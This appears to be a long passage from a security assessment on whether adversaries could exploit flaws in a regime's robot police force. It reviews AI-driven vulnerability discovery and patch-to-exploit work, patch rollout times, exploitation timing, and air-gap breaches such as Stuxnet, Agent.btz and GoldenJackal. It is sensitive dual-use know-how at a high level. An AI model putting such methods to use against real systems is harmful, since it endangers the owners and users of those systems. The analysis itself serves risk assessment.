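| Simecek and colleagues | Source code and the right files | 95 | 65 (68%) by the best model, 84 (88%) by all ten with added context |
| David and Gervais | Source code and the right files | 6 | 2 of the 6, in 6 of 54 attempts |

No model found the OpenBSD flaw in nine attempts, but David and Gervais used weak models. The one they call Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of a version from May 2025, and it succeeded once in 18 attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded five times. Their result mostly shows that a model can look in the right file and still miss the flaw, because the models tended to settle on another plausible defect and stop. HoF-Bench errs in the other direction and makes flaws look easier to find, because it includes only flaws that an AI system has already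 found.

The Windows test comes closest to a regime's problem, and the models in it often found different flaws. In one comparison, seven models made 110 finds of previously unknown flaws, but these came to only 70 distinct defects, so at least 30 of them were found by only one model. For 77 of the 110 finds, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a flaw in it. Simecek and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. One run each of four different models found 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four runs of the best model. With added context, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and no model found 11 of the others. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, which are web languages, while nine of the 11 were in C, a language used for much of the software inside machines.

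The fish-counting formula gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the 12 Windows components had. If the models found about 200 and Microsoft found 228, with 58 in common, the total was nearly 800, and probably more because both would have found the easy ones first. The rate of discovery also suggests that many flaws remained. GPT-6 Sol found 22 new ones in the second-to-last million tokens of output (the units of text a model produces) and 43 in the last million. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found one and two in the same final stretch, so a weaker model can run out of flaws it is able to find in software where a stronger one is still finding dozens.

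Of more than 200 flaws in the original Windows version, 146 still caused a crash nine months later, a loss of over a quarter. As a rough comparison, BUSBY lost 21% in its first year. The faster loss may reflect heavier searching in 2026 or only the attention Windows attracts, and Microsoft may have removed some of the flaws by accident.

### Rejected reports and minor bugs

False reports don't remove any flaw that an adversary could use, so the large totals need discounting. Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes real bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also covers only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. A newer Anthropic service leaves the checking to maintainers, and its results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck reports that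 curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

Curl is a hard case because people have searched it for flaws for years, and its maintainers were judging raw output. The security firms gave a high or critical rating to about three-quarters of the findings they assessed, but Anthropic prioritizes the findings it considers most serious. The share of useful findings across all software is presumably between these two results, but nobody has measured it.

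VulnCheck also linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. That is reasonable for attacks so far, and the *SoK* preprint likewise found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. But the low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence about whether AI searches shorten the life of a secret flaw. When Anthropic finds a flaw and a maintainer repairs it, anyone who was keeping it secret can no longer use it, even if nobody ever attacked with it.

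### Searching a regime's own code

Fewer attackers and defenders search for flaws in closed, in-house software. If each of $n$ independent groups has a 3% chance of finding a given flaw in a year, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.97^n$. This is 14% for five groups, close to RAND's hazard, and 78% for 50. A police robot's control software might have only two or three groups looking at it, which would favour an adversary who already has a flaw, but the same isolation makes it harder for the adversary to find one. RAND found similar exploit lifetimes for open and closed source, but this may not carry over to in-house software, because outsiders can't simply buy a copy to study.

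The regime has its own source code, while an outsider may have only a binary, the machine-readable form that runs on a captured or stolen robot. Kim and colleagues show that binaries offer much less protection than they once did. In their test, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws without symbols, the labels that name each part of a program, and 67% fewer without a disassembler, the tool that turns a binary into readable instructions. A regime can remove the labels, but it can't stop an outsider from using a disassembler. The models in this test also had a working copy of Windows that they could crash as often as they liked. An outsider with only one captured robot, or with encrypted software that won't run elsewhere, would do worse, while an insider with the source code would have none of these difficulties.

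Having the source code helps the owner only if the owner searches it well. None of the three tests compared source code with binaries for the same program, so the size of this advantage is unknown. A government that allowed only one approved model to search its security software would keep missing the same flaws however often it repeated the search, and an adversary with a different model could find them. In the Windows test, the three downloadable models found 13 to 19 flaws each, while the closed models found 25 to 116 each. A regime cut off from the best foreign models might therefore have to defend its robots with a weaker model than a hostile state would use against them. Citizens without access to the leading models would have the opposite problem, because they would be looking for flaws with a weaker model than the government's.

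As a rough adjustment, the assessor can assume that a thorough search by the owner would catch a quarter of the flaws an adversary might hold, as in the Windows test. A flaw with a 79% chance of lasting its first year would then have about a 59% chance. The tests would support any share from about a tenth to two-thirds. The share should be higher if the adversary found the flaw with the same model the owner uses, or if the flaw is of a type that is easy to find, and lower if a skilled person found it by an unusual route.

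Robots would also contain a lot of code that the regime didn't write. Anthropic's ledger includes publicly recorded flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and wolfSSL (an encryption library common in small devices). Researchers all over the world search such components, so a flaw in one is likely to stay secret for less time than a flaw in the robot's own control software. Because the fixes are public, the regime can use them even if nobody wants to help it. Its opponents can see them on the same day, and from then on, how long the flaw stays usable depends on how quickly the regime installs the fix.

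## How fast a fix reaches every machine

A flaw can stay usable for months after the owner of the machines learns of it. The owner has to confirm the flaw is real, write a fix, test it, release it and install it on each machine. Public figures rarely separate these five stages. Most cover either the time from report to release or the time an organisation takes to install a fix, so an assessor has to add the two.

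### From report to release

Confirming a flaw and drafting a fix can now take days. In mid-October 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents listed 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. They built working exploits for 948 separate flaws and wrote a patch for each. People still had to check the results. In an early run, 20 of 200 claimed exploits used a different flaw from the one the agent was assigned, so patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped them.

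When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws (6%) in the main version of the kernel. OpenAI was still sending reports then, so the 6% doesn't measure how fast maintainers work, but it does suggest that drafting the patch is no longer the slow step.

The best data on the full time from report to release comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. The NIST-led *SoK* sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found a median of 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter contains only 28 fixed cases. The yearly medians probably stay just under 120 days as much because of the deadline as because of the difficulty of the work. In 2026, Google took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws that outsiders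 reported in its Chrome browser, and 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system.

During these weeks, only the finder and the maker are supposed to know about the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, working from only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. *SoK* describes a similar problem with PHP, a language that runs many websites. Three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks in 2026, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed period of silence ended. A rumour among a regime's engineers or suppliers might therefore be enough for an outsider to build a working exploit while the repair is still under way.

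### How long installation takes

The patch half-life is the time it takes for half of the affected machines to receive a fix. Three recent sets of figures approximate it for ordinary organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports on a study published by the credit-rating agency Moody's on 19 October 2026, which used data from the security-rating company Bitsight. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* summarises the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers 13,000 organisations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. "Known exploited" flaws are those in a catalogue kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack.

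| Data | Start of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Public disclosure | Median of 87 days for known exploited flaws, 107 for others |
| Verizon | Apparently detection by the organisation | Median of 43 days to full patching, up from 32 a year earlier |
| Qualys | CISA's listing of the flaw | 35% of cases still open after 28 days |
| Qualys | Detection by the organisation | Median of 9 days to repair |

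Much of the difference comes from what each figure measures. Public disclosure can come weeks before an organisation notices that it has the flaw, which lengthens Moody's figure. "Full patching" in Verizon's figure is presumably reached only when the last machine is patched. If an organisation had 100 machines, and each unpatched machine had an even chance of receiving the fix in any nine-day period, patching them all would typically take about 65 days.

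Verizon also found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs, so it has the same bias as an average lifetime that leaves out surviving flaws. CyberScoop quotes Verizon's analysts as explaining that organisations often have too many vulnerabilities and too little time to patch them all.

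Moody's figure is the safest of these to use for a force whose units each manage their own machines, because it counts from disclosure and shows the slowest repairs. But it is already dated, since the Bitsight data behind it are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's warns that repair times may have changed since then.

### The curve and its tail

With a half-life of $h$ days, the simplest formula for the share of machines still unpatched after $t$ days is

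$$u(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

With a half-life of 87 days, about 5% of machines are still unpatched after a year. With a half-life of three days, about 0.1% are still unpatched after a month, or ten of the 10,000 patrol robots in the invented case.

The formula assumes that every unpatched machine is equally likely to receive the fix each day, whether it is in daily use or in storage. In practice, the number of unpatched machines falls quickly at first and then levels off. Abbasi counts 527 million cases in 2025, each a known exploited flaw on one machine. Organisations had repaired 12% of them before CISA listed the flaw, and 35% were still open 28 days after the listing. An exponential curve through those two points has a half-life of 21 days and would leave about 3,000 cases open after a year. Abbasi instead puts the long tail at 9%, or roughly 47 million cases that are unlikely to be repaired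 soon.

A better formula sets aside a share $c$ of machines that won't receive the fix in any relevant time:

$$u(t) = c + (1 - c)\,2^{-t/h}.$$

If the number of unpatched patrol robots halved every three days, about ten would remain unpatched after a month. With 2% of the robots in storage, under repair or out of contact, about 210 would. The difference would matter mainly to plotters, who may need only a small share of the force.

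### When attacks begin

Time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's fix or disclosure to the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. The best-known series comes from Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports averages of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary, Kutscher (2026) interprets the last figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out.

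That average includes only flaws that somebody exploited. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts observed attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. A mean time to exploit of minus seven therefore doesn't imply that attackers exploit most flaws before the repair.

The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most of the flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit ten flaws, four of them 40 days before the patch and six 15 days after it. The mean is minus seven days. A few long-running secret attacks can lower the real average in the same way.

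Measures that are less sensitive to such cases have barely moved. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their entry in the public catalogue, *SoK* found that the median time from entry to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of entry, with no trend. Mandiant's mean had already fallen to five days in 2023, before AI models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain most of the decline.

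The security company Rapid7 found that exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure in the third quarter of 2026, and that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* notes that these figures are based on 43 flaws of high or critical severity. Of those, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user. Attackers would be expected to use such flaws first, and a flaw that requires physical access to a robot would probably go unexploited for longer.

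These figures matter to an adversary who waits for a fix to reveal the flaw, not to one who already has a zero-day. Waiting for the fix seems to be becoming more common. From 2025 to 2026, the number of exploited flaws in Google's data rose from about 11 a month to 18, while zero-days rose from eight to 11. More than half of the increase came from n-days, and Google's analysts suggest that AI tools may be making it easier to turn a patch into an attack. The low overall rate of exploitation shouldn't reassure a regime much, because most catalogued flaws are in products that few attackers care about, while a national police force's software would attract attacks from hostile states and the country's own citizens.

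### When the fix reveals the flaw

Anyone who can read a fix can see where the flaw was. Makers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and this delay is called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much an attacker could do in that gap. They and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

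GLM 5.3 built a working attack on all six. Each attack used a web page that read a file from any visitor's computer. The model had up to 48 hours per version, its fastest success took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total because the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment. An adversary preparing to attack a regime's robots would face a similar initial cost, then a low one for each new fix.

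The published fixes weren't enough on their own to attack the most recent Firefox versions. Those attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

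A regime wouldn't publish its source code, but it would have to put the fix on its machines. An outsider with copies of the software from before and after the update could compare them to find the flaw. Ament and colleagues report that Anthropic has shown its Mythos model doing this with Windows, although they haven't tested whether downloadable models can. Once an outsider obtained a patched robot, all the robots still waiting for the update could be in danger.

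Whether the outsider gains anything depends on how long the exploit takes to build compared with the half-life. The figures below assume that the outsider gets the patched software on the day the rollout begins and that the simple exponential formula holds. Two days is the limit in the Firefox test, and 22 days is the median that Ablon and Bogart found for human specialists.

| Patch half-life | Unpatched when a two-day exploit is ready | Unpatched when a 22-day exploit is ready |
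|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 63% | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 82% | 11% |
| 27 days | 95% | 57% |
| 87 days | 98% | 84% |

A regime with a three-day patching half-life would have fixed almost all of its robots before human specialists had a working exploit. If a model could produce the exploit in two days, most of the robots would still be exposed. An adversary who needed more than half of them would then have about one day to act before too few remained vulnerable. The fix itself would have created that window, because the adversary knew nothing of the flaw until the regime began to repair it.

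### More findings than repairs

AI searches have produced far more flaw reports in 2026 than maintainers could handle. The number of flaws disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

Anthropic's public ledger is weak evidence that repairs are falling behind, though it is often cited for this. VulnCheck found that between 8 September and 2 November the ledger gained 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217. Garrity calls this a staggering failure, but most of those findings are candidates that nobody has confirmed or reported, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The 217 is also well below the 629 patched reports that Anthropic counts.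 The ledger covers reports to open-source projects, so it omits repairs that companies make to their own products after searching them with the same model.

*SoK* divides fixes by reports sent, which gives a fairer comparison. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Many of these reports are recent, so both shares should rise. Fix rates were also low before AI was used to search for bugs. From 2019 to 2023, maintainers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days. Projects that built Google's OSS-Fuzz testing service into their own work fixed 71% in the same time.

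A regime that controls its own code would be closer to the OSS-Fuzz projects, because it would employ both the people who find flaws and the people who repair them. *SoK* notes that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after they began searching their own code with AI. For the open-source parts of its robots, a regime could write its own patches instead of waiting for volunteers, but it would then have to keep its version in step with everyone else's.

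It isn't clear how long the surge will last. Hendrix and Faler cite a report in The Register that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the number of patches prompted by AI has peaked. The number of public records in *SoK* was still rising in October. While the backlog lasts, a regime's engineers have to choose which flaws to repair first, and the flaw an adversary holds may be far down the list.

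### Fixes that fail

Some fixes don't remove the flaw. Li and Paxson's 2017 study, which *SoK* cites, found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes were incomplete. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security has since searched public records for fixes that a later notice described as incomplete or bypassable. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* reports that he found the share of such fixes among open-source projects on GitHub rose about eightfold in 2026. Fixes for known exploited flaws failed about four times as often as fixes for other flaws from the same vendors.

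Closer inspection could explain part of either figure. Yomtov thinks that more people study the patch when a flaw has been exploited, and AI tools have made that easier. The eightfold rise also doesn't show what share of fixes now fail, so the older 7% is still the better starting figure, though it may be too low for flaws that attackers care about.

In February 2026 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that a hacking group was already using. The security company Akamai then found a way around the patch. Microsoft fixed this second flaw in April, and attackers exploited it as well. A fix released in March for the webmail program Roundcube needed three corrections, in May, July and August.

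Slow installation leaves part of an automated security force vulnerable, but an incomplete fix can leave all of it vulnerable while its owner believes the problem is over. If 7% of machines miss an update, the other 93% are safe, whereas an update with a 7% chance of being incomplete has a 7% chance of protecting none of them. If a second fix takes two months, this risk adds only about four days to the average repair, but an adversary would care about the one case in 14 in which the flaw stays usable for two more months. An assessor should estimate that case separately instead of adding four days to the average.

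### Fixes that stop the machines

Hurried patching can also disable the systems it is meant to protect. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that some systems failed to come back up after patches for the October PHP flaws, and that this happened at the NSA. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

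The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Senator Mark Warner attributed the disruptions as a whole to the rush to fix flaws. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* quotes the former deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger, who suspected that several simultaneous patches had caused the NSA's outage. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer, but did not explain what the fix was for. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that a router was the main suspected cause of the FAA's outage. The NSA's outage is thus the only one that a current or former official linked specifically to security patches.

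A regime that sends a faulty update to every robot in one night could disable its entire police force without its opponents using any exploit. Testing missed the defect that shut down F-22s at the date line, and a hurried security fix would get less testing than a fighter's original software. The regime could reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and watching them, but that would slow the rollout and give outsiders more time to study the fix.

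### One owner and one update channel

Most of the delays in Moody's and Verizon's figures come from thousands of separate organisations making their own decisions. A regime that owns a single update channel could order every machine to install a fix. The closest civilian equivalent is automatic updates for browsers and phones. *SoK* cites a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable computers. Silent updates, which install without asking the user, took 27 days to reach half the machines, only about a third less than the 41 days for manual updates.

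Google has tried to release Chrome fixes faster. It has issued weekly security updates since 2023, and its *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* announces that full versions will also come out more often. Yet *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a Google release note from June with 28 security fixes, says the update will roll out "over the coming days/weeks". Google may also withhold details of the flaws until most users have the fix. Organisations that need more time can use a version with an eight-week cycle, SC Media reports, so some owners choose slower updates even when faster ones are available.

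Some of the 27 days is presumably due to computers that are switched off and people who don't restart their browsers. A regime could order robots to restart, but it couldn't reach those that had no power or no connection. It would also have more to test than a browser maker does, because a faulty update could make an armed robot fire or ignore an order to stop. The regime would want to try the fix on real machines, with their weapons and sensors, before sending it to the rest.

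Patching also takes robots off duty, which limits how many the regime can update at once. Suppose it is willing to withdraw a tenth of its 10,000 patrol robots at a time, and each needs a day at a depot for installation and checks. The rollout takes ten days, with half the robots patched after five. The unpatched share falls in a straight line to zero, which an exponential curve would never reach. During a revolt the regime might not be able to spare even a tenth, and the rollout would stall when its opponents most wanted to use the flaw.

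For the estimate, the assessor needs the time from the day the regime learns of the flaw to the day half the force has the fix. Chrome's 36 to 45 days for a fix, plus 27 days for silent installation, gives nine to ten weeks, a reasonable central figure for a regime with its own engineers and one update channel. A regime that treated the flaw as an emergency might need only a week or two (it took ten days in the invented case), but no study has measured a repair that fast across a whole armed force. A regime that depended on outside suppliers and left installation to local units might need 96 to 119 days for the fix and another 87 to install it, or about six to seven months in total.

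Even the slowest of these repairs takes much less time than the years an undisclosed flaw can last, so slow repair matters most to an adversary who can learn of the flaw only from the fix.

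## Whether isolation keeps an attacker out

An adversary who can't reach the machines can't use a flaw in them, even one that stays secret for years. An owner can try to keep adversaries out by disconnecting the network from everything else. State-backed groups have crossed such air gaps for about twenty years, nearly always to steal information. Their successes show that isolated networks can be breached, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could stop thousands of isolated machines at once.

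### Seventeen tools for crossing an air gap

The fullest count comes from the Slovak security company ESET (2021), which reviewed every malware framework (a set of malicious programs that work together) then known to target air-gapped networks. It found 17, four of which became known in the first half of 2020.

To qualify, a framework had to create a hidden offline channel between the isolated machine and the attacker. The channel could run both ways or only carry stolen data out. This definition excludes a program that someone carries in to wreck a machine and that never sends anything back, which partly explains ESET's finding that all 17 frameworks did some form of espionage. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* explains that Stuxnet, which is famous for sabotage, qualifies because it also collected information about engineering projects.

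All 17 used USB drives to cross the air gap, and all attacked Windows. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, the Windows feature that can start a program when someone inserts a drive. Over ten years Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts, so when a patch closed one flaw, attackers could often find another. They may not have needed a new flaw to attack machines that were patched late.

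The focus on Windows may partly reflect where security companies look, since ESET learns of new threats mainly from computers that run its products. A patrol robot would probably run a different operating system, but the laptop a technician plugs into it might well run Windows.

About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their operators had to decide in advance what the program would do, and could not update it or give it orders afterwards. Most of the two-way frameworks accepted only a few commands, such as copying certain files or running a program stored on the drive.

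Researchers have also shown in laboratories that an infected computer can leak data through inaudible sound, radio emissions, heat or a blinking light. ESET found no publicly analysed attack that used any of these channels. They are also slow. *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a radio technique that sends up to 60 bytes a second, so a one-megabyte document would take more than four and a half hours. These channels work only once malicious code is inside, so they don't help an attacker get in.

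### Remote operators and people on site

ESET divides the frameworks into "connected" and "offline". With a connected framework, the attacker first infects an ordinary computer that has internet access, often by email. When someone inserts a USB drive, the malware copies itself onto it. An employee later carries the drive to the isolated network, usually without knowing what is on it, and carries the stolen data back the same way. The attacker can be in another country, but depends on the employee's habit of moving drives between the two.

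An offline framework uses no internet-connected computer, so someone on site has to prepare the drive, run the program and collect the results. Offline frameworks are rarer and suit an adversary who already has an insider.

Careless handling of drives is common enough for the remote method to work. When researchers at the University of Illinois left 297 flash drives around their campus, people plugged in 48% of them, the first within six minutes, according to the Hindustan Times. Staff at a regime's armouries are presumably more careful than students, so the rate there would probably be lower, but an attacker may need only one drive to get through.

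### Agent.btz, Stuxnet and GoldenJackal

In 2008 somebody at a base in the Middle East put an infected flash drive into an American military laptop. The worm on it, later named Agent.btz, spread through the classified and unclassified networks of US Central Command. Lawfare reports that National Security Agency analysts found it on SIPRNet and JWICS, two networks that carry classified communications. According to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), they noticed it because it was sending out signals meant for its creator. The head of US Cyber Command dated the intrusion to late 2008 in a speech reported by The Washington Times (2010), so the worm probably went unnoticed for months at most.

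Removing it took the Pentagon far longer, nearly 14 months according to Brookings, and Dawn reports that new versions were still troubling American networks three years after the attack. The attack's effect is less clear. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever and blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but insiders doubted that it was a foreign spy attack. The public accounts describe how plans could have leaked but don't show that any did.

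Stuxnet is the main case of an attack on an isolated system causing physical damage. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, mostly on computers in Iran. It could run from a USB drive without anyone launching it, and it targeted one particular industrial control system. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* says it destroyed numerous centrifuges at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The article says operatives inserted the drive, but the security firm Symantec, which analyzed the worm, could only guess that "a willing or unknowing third party" had brought one in. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. Neither government has published when the worm entered Natanz, so it is uncertain how long it went undetected there.

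The timeline is better documented for GoldenJackal, an espionage group of unknown origin that used USB drives to take documents, images and encryption keys from isolated machines. The Russian security company Kaspersky dates the start of the group's operations to June 2019. The earliest attack that ESET's later report could attribute to the group was in August 2019, at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* lists a second attack on the embassy in July 2021 and one on a European government organisation from May 2022 to March 2024.

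Kaspersky first described GoldenJackal publicly in May 2023, almost four years after the group began operating. The attack on the European organisation continued for ten months after that. SecurityWeek reports that most of the earlier frameworks were no longer detected soon after disclosure, probably because their operators stopped using them. ESET says that out-of-date security software on the isolated machines may also have missed them. GoldenJackal built two separate toolsets in five years, so it had a replacement for the first, which ESET saw only in the 2019 attack. ESET has never traced how the group first got in.

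### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The clearest new case is a set of tools that the security company Zscaler found in December 2025 and attributes to a North Korean group. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, reports that the tools use removable drives to carry commands into isolated networks and stolen data out, and can record keystrokes, sound and video. Park does not name any isolated network that the tools entered, so the case shows intent and capability but no confirmed breach.

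A worm that IBM discovered in August 2025 is a more doubtful case. It runs only on devices with a Thai internet address. Because it uses USB drives, IBM infers in *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, merilis backdoor Toneshell yang diperbarui* that the Chinese-linked group behind it may be trying to reach air-gapped government systems. That is a reasonable guess about the motive, but it isn't evidence that the worm can cross an air gap.

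Adding GoldenJackal's two toolsets and the North Korean one to ESET's 17 gives at least 20 publicly known frameworks. There may be more, because this tally includes only the cases described here.

In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described how a Chinese-linked group, Velvet Ant, had reached a network segment with no direct internet access at a major organisation. The earliest traces dated from 2016, making this the longest intrusion of the period. *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) and other accounts call the network air-gapped, but it had links to the organisation's other systems, so it wouldn't belong in the count. The attackers broke into servers that faced the internet and moved inward from there (Mitchell, 2026, *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*). In July 2025 Sygnia had reported a similar campaign against isolated networks, in which the attackers went through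 the software that runs virtual machines (TechIntelPro, 2025, *Sygnia Uncovers Fire Ant*).

An assessor should therefore ask what an owner means by "isolated". If a regime's robots take software from a server, and an engineer's office computer can reach that server, an outsider may be able to get in over the network without a USB drive. A patrol robot that takes orders by radio isn't air-gapped either.

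After getting in, Velvet Ant also replaced the programs that check passwords with altered copies, some of which accepted the group's own secret password. The Hacker News (2026) points out that patching doesn't solve this, because the attackers were no longer relying on a flaw. The estimate has to allow for this, since its formula for the window assumes that a repair shuts the adversary out. That holds for an adversary who is still outside when the fix arrives, but one who entered earlier and left a back door can keep control of a fully patched machine.

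Muncaster suggests that AI will reduce the expertise and time such an intrusion takes. That is plausible, given how well models now find flaws, but an intrusion that began in 2016 can't be evidence for it.

### Insiders, update drives and tampered goods

India's air force chief, Ashutosh Dixit, said in 2026 that adversaries were turning to insiders because his country's defence networks are air-gapped. An insider needs no exploit to copy files they are already allowed to open. After Agent.btz, the Pentagon banned thumb drives and added new defences, but according to the government's charges, an Army intelligence analyst still passed huge amounts of material from a classified network to WikiLeaks (Washington Post, quoted in emptywheel 2011).

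Insiders can also connect an isolated network to the outside without meaning to help an attacker. Someone at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory attached a credit-card-sized computer to its network without permission, and in April 2018 a hacker got in through it. The hacker went undetected for about ten months and took about 500 megabytes of data. The laboratory's network wasn't air-gapped, but an unapproved device with a radio could give an attacker a way into one that was.

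Isolated machines still need software, maps and orders, and whatever carries these in can also carry malware. In Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, Henkel, then a junior member of the Air Force, recalls that pilots planned missions on a classified system and carried the data to the aircraft on a disc, and later on thumb drives. He says personnel in Afghanistan bought the drives in local shops because that was easier than ordering them from home, and enemies noticed and began supplying the sellers with infected ones. This is one man's recollection, and the excerpt doesn't describe any harm to an aircraft. But a regime that updates its robots by hand would rely on the same kind of delivery, and would have to trust everyone who makes, stores and carries the drives.

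An adversary can also alter the equipment before the owner receives it. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israel, which later acknowledged the operation, had arranged for explosives to be put in the devices before Hezbollah bought them. Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it considered them harder to track than phones.

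The pagers had no software flaw that a patch could have fixed, and inspecting the code alone wouldn't have revealed the explosive. They weren't isolated either, because a pager exists to receive messages. Still, this is the clearest case of someone preparing thousands of an opponent's devices in advance and setting them all off together. The attack required control of a supplier, which a foreign intelligence service might get but a protest movement almost certainly couldn't.

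### One machine or thousands at once

Nearly every known breach of an air gap was an attempt to steal information, which requires much less than halting a police force. A spy may find the documents he wants on one infected machine, and it doesn't matter much whether they arrive this week or next month. A saboteur has to reach a large share of the force's machines and make them all fail at a time when the failure is useful to him.

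The difference is large when the machines sit in separate networks. Suppose the 10,000 patrol robots of the invented case belong to 50 isolated depots of 200 robots each, and an adversary has a 30% chance of getting into any given depot, independently of the others. The chance of getting into at least one is

$$1 - 0.7^{50},$$

which is practically certain. To reach more than half of the robots, the adversary must get into at least 26 depots, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. A plotter who needs only a quarter of the robots must get into 13, which has about a 78% chance. Isolation of this kind would thus protect the regime much better against people trying to stop most of its force than against a small group trying to seize part of it.

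The calculation changes if the depots share a source of updates. If one central office prepares the update drives for every depot, an adversary with a 30% chance of corrupting those drives has a 30% chance of reaching all 10,000 robots. The air gap around each depot doesn't stop this attack, because the guards carry the corrupted drive across it. An assessor should therefore count the places where software enters the force before counting the networks.

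A worm that spreads by itself could also reach many depots, but its makers would have trouble aiming it, and each extra infection would give someone another chance to notice it. Check Point Research investigated an infection at a European healthcare institution, where a USB drive had brought in malware that a Chinese-linked espionage group had released in Southeast Asia. The group's malware had spread through USB drives to networks around the world that were not its main targets.

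Isolation also makes an attack harder to time. An order carried by USB drive arrives when somebody next plugs one in, which could be Monday at one depot and three weeks later at another. To make isolated machines fail together, an attacker would have to set the time in advance or use a signal the machines already receive. Plotters can set a time in advance, but people facing a sudden crackdown usually can't.

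Stuxnet shows that code can damage machinery behind an air gap without live control from outside. But it targeted one kind of equipment at one plant, and a government had reason to prepare the attack over a long period. The pager attack hit many devices at a chosen moment, but those devices could receive a radio signal. Neither attack is a precedent for making many separately isolated machines fail together through a software flaw.

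### Why there is no breach rate

Nobody can calculate the yearly chance that someone gets across a given air gap, because the number of breaches and the number of isolated networks under attack are both unknown. Owners seldom announce failed attempts, and they can't announce attempts that nobody noticed.

ESET counted 17 frameworks over 15 years, slightly more than one a year, but each is a tool that may have entered dozens of networks or none. Some targeted security forces. Trend Micro's *Tropic Trooper's USBferry Targets Air-Gapped Networks* describes attacks on physically isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries, but a list of targets doesn't show how often the attackers gave up.

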